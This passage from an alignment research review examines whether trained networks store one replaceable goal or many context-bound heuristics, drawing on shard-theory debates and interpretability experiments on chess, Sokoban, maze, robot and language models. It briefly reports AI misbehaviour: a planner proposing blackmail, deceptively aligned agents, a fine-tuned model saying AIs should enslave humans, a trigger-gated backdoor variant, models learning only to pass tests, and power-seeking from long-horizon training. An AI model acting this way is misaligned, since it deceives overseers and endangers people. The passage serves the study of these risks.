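Nora Belrose and Pope make a more general case in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay against one argument that AIs will scheme. They distinguish two views of goals. According to goal realism, an AI has an underlying goal that explains its behavior. According to goal reductionism, the AI learns many context-dependent heuristics, and a "goal" is an observer's summary of the resulting behavior.

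Belrose and Pope defend reductionism partly through a puzzle raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Where most small black dots are flies, a frog that snaps at flies and one that snaps at black dots eat equally well, so natural selection cannot favor one aim over the other. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope conclude that there is no precise inner aim to select, and that evolution and gradient descent only need to produce the right behavior in situations the system is likely to meet. The aim can still matter in other situations, however, as in the red-door maze.

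Belrose and Pope argue against SLOT on the grounds that goal slots are inefficient. They quote Millidge, who argues that a fully flexible system must keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal in case it is relevant to another goal, and cannot specialize its algorithms to exploit the structure of one task. Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules.

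The comparison with separately trained modules is weak evidence about what happens inside a network trained as a whole, which might develop its own division between planner and goal. Millidge's argument is stronger, but its force depends on how many goals the network must pursue in training. A network that only pursues one goal doesn't need the flexibility to pursue others, but a network that must follow many different instructions, or solve many kinds of subproblem, needs much of the extra information that flexibility requires anyway.

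Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit inner objective may not describe a system's behavior. They imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate N operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system searches over plans and has an objective, but its behavior also depends on which plans the language model tends to generate.

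With N = 1,024, the classifier supplies at most about ten bits of selection. If the language model proposes a certain blackmail scheme once in a billion attempts, the scheme will appear among the candidates in about one run in a million. Nearly every candidate will be an ordinary medical plan, and the classifier can only choose among the candidates it is given. CONTROL fails here because the objective has too little influence.

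Belrose and Pope argue that a very large N would not fix this. The system would find plans that exploit the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. The classifier learned from past medical plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give its best scores to hacking or blackmail. In this case, though, the system does choose plans by a fixed objective, which is a low classifier score. "Avoid lawsuits" was an inaccurate label for that objective, like the misleading variable names in Filan's program.

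The example therefore shows that a system can have an explicit objective without coherently pursuing what that objective is supposed to represent. It does not refute CONTROL for every system. The hospital classifier recognizes features of plans, but a stronger grader might predict each plan's consequences in detail, even for plans unlike any in its training data. If a capable planner also generated candidates aimed at the goal, unusual plans that would prevent lawsuits could appear and score well. Belrose and Pope's case against CONTROL depends on their doubt that training would produce such a grader. They doubt it because the highest-scoring inputs to trained classifiers look nothing like competent plans.

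On the AXRP podcast, Pope described human values in similar terms, as a tendency to think of certain plans combined with preferences among them. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building will first imagine firefighters rescuing her, and it will not occur to them that an explosion could also get her body out. If values lie partly in the process that proposes plans, replacing the objective that ranks the plans would leave some of the old values in place.

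### Whether shards merge into one goal

Wentworth extends the compression argument into an objection to shard theory, arguing that a collection of shards takes more space to describe than a search process and a simple objective. This assumes that gradient descent favors short descriptions, which Vendrov doubts. The argument also supports a shared planner better than it supports a single goal. Once a network has a planner, each shard only needs to specify a subgoal and when to pursue it, so a dozen shards might add little to the length of the network's description.

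Thane Ruthenis regards shards as a stage in an agent's development. *Value Formation* describes a path from a bundle of heuristics to a superintelligent mesa-optimizer, and *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that training pushes agents toward a single goal. Together, shards can approximate the base objective in familiar environments. But if training is diverse enough, any such approximation will fail somewhere, and the agent will do well everywhere only if it represents the base objective and pursues it directly. Ruthenis adds that some training situations leave an agent with too few resources to pursue any other goal. Ruthenis expects real training, which might stop partway, to produce an imperfect proxy for the base objective.

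A commenter replied that a deceptively aligned agent with a different fixed goal could behave just as well in training. Ruthenis then argued more specifically that an agent in a very diverse environment cannot store every heuristic it needs, so it must be able to generate new ones, and that this generator would have authority over the shards. The commenter asked why shards could not call the generator as a temporary subroutine, store what it produced and carry on as before. Ruthenis was unsure whether the generator would be a fixed outer loop or would emerge from the shards. A diverse environment may therefore favor SEARCH and SLOT without producing CONTROL.

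Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, suggests that values can become more systematic as simple heuristics combine into larger, more goal-directed parts. For example, ordinary moral shards, such as caring about other people's welfare, can develop into a subagent that reasons like a strict utilitarian. That part of the mind could be coherent but might still have to compete with others. Ngo complained that shard theorists were neglecting how values become more systematic, and Turner acknowledged a substantial gap in the theory.

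Turner's own account also ends with something close to a single goal. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) imagines training a robot by rewarding it near diamonds as it completes increasingly difficult tasks. The robot develops a strong diamond shard, along with shards for power, games and human approval. At first these conflict. The robot might stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 others, when it could have done both by acquiring the others first. Once it can reflect on such mistakes, its shards agree on a more consistent policy, in what Turner calls a "values handshake". The robot ends up with a stable utility function that applies in every context.

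Turner and Ruthenis thus both allow for CONTROL in advanced agents but disagree about what the final goal would contain. Turner expects a compromise among shards and thinks it would be extremely hard to get an agent that optimizes only diamonds.

In *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*, Nate Soares doubted that diamonds would have much place in the compromise. He argued that tasks that require thinking would reward internal goals such as understanding the world, and that the robot might learn to value glittering things or being near diamonds. Turner agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly, but he considered this a research question and thought fairly simple interventions could plausibly solve it.

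Soares also argued that the result of reflection depends heavily on how an agent resolves its conflicts. Many people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but could drop a nuclear bomb. If they noticed this, they might decide to care more about distant people or less about those in front of them. A weaker feeling can also override a stronger one, as when a person who enjoys mocking opponents gives it up because of a faint unease. If Soares is right, researchers could measure the strength of every shard in a network and still not be able to predict the goal it would settle on.

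## What experiments on trained networks have found

Games are a good place to look for learned planning, because researchers can work out the best plan themselves and check whether a network represents it. Experiments on game-playing networks support SEARCH much better than they support SLOT or CONTROL.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an external tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network on its own. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters and chooses a move in a single pass. It computes separate activations (the intermediate numbers a network produces) for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could look for signs of a future move on the square where the piece would land.

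The researchers chose about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of the network does not. Each solution contains at least two moves by the player, with the opponent's reply in between. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice of move. They then copied activations from the changed board into the network as it processed the original board, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the player's second move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was 0.55 for the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple model that reads information from activations. It predicted the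 player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers more than one, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this depends heavily on the position. Both results support SEARCH. However, Leela's developers train the network to match the move choices of a tree search, so its training data already contained the results of planning.

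The look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, and probes could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations in layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

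Leela's training targets might have favored the safe moves, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates those targets. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. The caution therefore seems to be a habit that suits ordinary positions and carries over to positions where it is wrong. This counts against CONTROL, because a learned preference can override a plan that would win. Someone who thinks the network has one goal could reply that caution is an inaccurate heuristic for winning rather than a competing goal.

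None of these experiments tests SLOT. The change to layer 13 affected how the network evaluated danger, but its plans were still aimed at winning at chess. To test SLOT, researchers would have to give the network a different goal, such as moving its king across the board, and check whether its look-ahead served that goal.

### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent in these experiments is a recurrent network that updates its internal state three times before each move. It learned only from reward, with no planner to imitate and no built-in model of the game, so it is better evidence than Leela that training alone can produce planning.

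Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to decode, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these directions formed a plan. The agent extended its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed them when a route turned out to be blocked.

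Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to represent "never" along the short route and a direction of travel at the start of the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way and solve the level in 98.8% of cases, and push a box the long way in 80.6%. When the edits used random probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The plans therefore affect what the agent does. But the edits changed only the route, and the agent still put every box on a target.

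Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent and could predict at least 90% of its box moves 50 steps in advance. The agent sometimes walked in circles early in a level, which reduced its reward but gave it time to improve its plan. When they made it process the first observation for six extra steps, about 75% of the early circling disappeared. If they forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better one. Changing the agent's goal lastingly would therefore require editing whatever generates the plans.

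Taufeeque and colleagues could not find any representation of how good each plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search in the sense of generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value. A follow-up the next year, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a mechanism that does choose between routes:

1. Some of the network's channels (grids of activations that cover the board) each stand for a direction of movement. A high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move in that direction from there.
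2. The network starts paths at the boxes and the targets, and learned weights extend them square by square.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Clearing the contents of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

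The follow-up calls this agent a mesa-optimizer and compares the values in its path channels to a value function. Unlike the training reward, which penalized each step by 0.1, these values do not reflect a path's length. The agent still prefers short routes, but only because a short path finishes connecting a box to a target before a long one does. Because the preference comes from how the planner works, a researcher who found and replaced an explicit goal representation would leave this preference in place.

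No agent in these experiments received a new goal, such as pushing boxes into corners, and pursued it competently. In the closest result, strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 allowed an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. This extends the same planning to a larger board, so it is good evidence for SEARCH but little evidence about SLOT.

### Moving the cheese

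In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tried to redirect an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A model that used only three distances predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps along the path, so seeing cheese nearby seems to have made the agent more likely to pursue it.

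About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

Mini and colleagues measured the reliability of their edits as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct route to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 with one edited activation and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1.3% of the time, although it could make a wrong turn and still arrive. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder targets. Moving the cheese worked better than any of the edits, which suggests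 that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

Supporters of retargeting can cite this experiment because a tiny edit redirected the agent's existing navigation skills without retraining. Shard theorists can cite it because the network had at least two goals, and context affected which one it pursued. Mini and colleagues could also influence the two goals separately. Subtracting the difference in activations between mazes with and without cheese made the agent less likely to seek cheese, and adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to go there. The two edits also worked when applied together.

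Both readings may overstate what the edit did. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from detecting cheese, so the edited activation may have made the network detect cheese in a new place. That would change where the network goes without changing its goal. The experiment also did not show that the network compares routes, so it is weak evidence for SLOT.

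### Changing a robot's instruction from inside

Recent work on robots comes closer to finding a replaceable goal. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) studied π0.5, a network that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In one simulated scene, the instruction was to pick up the bowl on the stove, and a second bowl stood on a wooden cabinet. The researchers left the instruction unchanged but replaced the network's internal features for "stove" with its features for "wooden cabinet". With the best set of features, the robot moved the cabinet bowl in all 20 attempts, while random replacements never had this effect.

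Results in five other scenes depended on which features were replaced. A simpler method, which copied the whole internal state of the word from the other instruction, worked in all 10 attempts in both scenes where the instructions differed by location.

The depth of the edit also mattered. The part of the network that reads the instruction and images has 18 layers, numbered from 0. Edits to the goal word worked up to layer 6 when the instructions differed in an object's location, but only up to layer 2 when they differed in which object to move. Edits at later layers, up to layer 13, worked only if they also changed the activations for the camera images. The goal is easy to separate from the representation of the scene near the input, but the network soon mixes the two.

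*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a similar result for four robot networks. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and restored the robot's choice of goal by editing one layer. In one network, π0.5, a single direction in activation space could represent the goal at every word of the instruction, while another, SmolVLA, needed a different edit at each position.

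In both studies, the robots could already perform the second task when asked. These networks therefore have something like SLOT for goals that their training covered, but the experiments do not show that they could pursue an unfamiliar goal or that they search.

### Planning and prompted goals in language models

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. The model ended that line with "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and with "green" when they inserted "green". This supports SEARCH over a short distance. It also resembles SLOT on a small scale, because the model could write toward whichever word the researchers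 supplied. But the word is a subgoal that lasts for one line, so the result is not evidence for or against CONTROL.

Language models can also represent which action is better without taking it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on navigating a small grid and shopping on a simulated website. They trained probes to rank the available actions by how well each would turn out. In the grid, the probe was right and the model's choice was wrong in 34.2% to 58.3% of situations, depending on the model, while the reverse happened in at most 1.8%. In shopping, only the probe was right in 39.8% to 43.9% of situations, and only the model was right in 8.3% to 12.7%.

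A probe can find information that the model never uses to evaluate actions. Editing activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues had more success with edits based on how activations naturally change when one action becomes better than another. By combining these edits with the probe, they raised one model's average shopping reward from 0.358 to 0.452. As in Leela, the model contained information favoring the right action, but that information did not reliably determine its choice.

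Some researchers use "mesa-optimization" for something quite different. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers*, argued that transformers can learn to fit a small model to the examples in their input. In the simplest case, the input contains pairs (x_i, y_i), and the network reduces the error

L(W) = ½ Σ_i ‖W x_i − y_i‖²

Here W is a temporary set of values that the network computes from the examples, while its trained parameters stay fixed. This is optimization inside a trained network, but *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* distinguishes it from agentic behavior because its objective is prediction error on the input. An objective such as fitting a line through some points doesn't involve any preference about what happens in the world.

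Modern language models also look highly retargetable, since the same model can be prompted to plan a holiday, debug a program or argue either side of a case. But this flexibility doesn't show whether the model has a fixed goal of its own. It might have no goal beyond the current request, or it might follow requests because doing so serves a fixed goal, such as approval. It could perform the same on the request either way.

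In one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with no instruction, presumably because it had learned what to do in familiar scenes. Removing the prompt therefore doesn't show whether the model has a stored goal, since this default behavior could come from such a goal or from many associations between scenes and actions.

### What further training changes

If one stored goal controlled a model's behavior, training that altered the goal should affect behavior in many contexts at once. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found such an effect. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training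 data explained that the insecure code was for a security class.

The result shows that very different behaviors can depend on something that training changes all at once. But the model still gave acceptable answers to most of the questions. In another version of the experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so if it had a goal slot, the slot's contents depended on context.

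Other training has had narrower effects. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehavior. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results on separate audits did not. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalized better, and cut the model's own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

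The slot and shard theories can each explain both broad and narrow changes, so the breadth of a change is not clear evidence for either theory. A broad change could come from new contents in a slot, or from strengthening one shard that is active in many contexts. A narrow change could mean that training altered one shard, or that the model learned how to behave on a particular kind of test while its goal stayed the same.

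More behavioral data would not remove this ambiguity. Suppose an agent goes to the cheese when it is within five squares and to the corner otherwise. An observer can describe this as two shards, or as one objective that assigns different values to the cheese at different distances. Both descriptions predict the same actions, so the observer would have to examine the network's internals to tell them apart. If researchers could replace one representation and the agent then competently pursued an unfamiliar goal in many contexts, that would be strong evidence for a slot. Needing to edit several representations, each active in different contexts, would favor shards.

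Hubinger's more recent account of the risk does not depend on whether networks have crisp goals. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger considers it unlikely that pretraining alone would produce a coherent misaligned agent, and worries most about reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world. Such training rewards models for achieving outcomes over long periods, and gaining resources and influence helps with almost any outcome. A model could therefore learn to seek power whether it stored a single goal or had many habits that pushed in the same direction.
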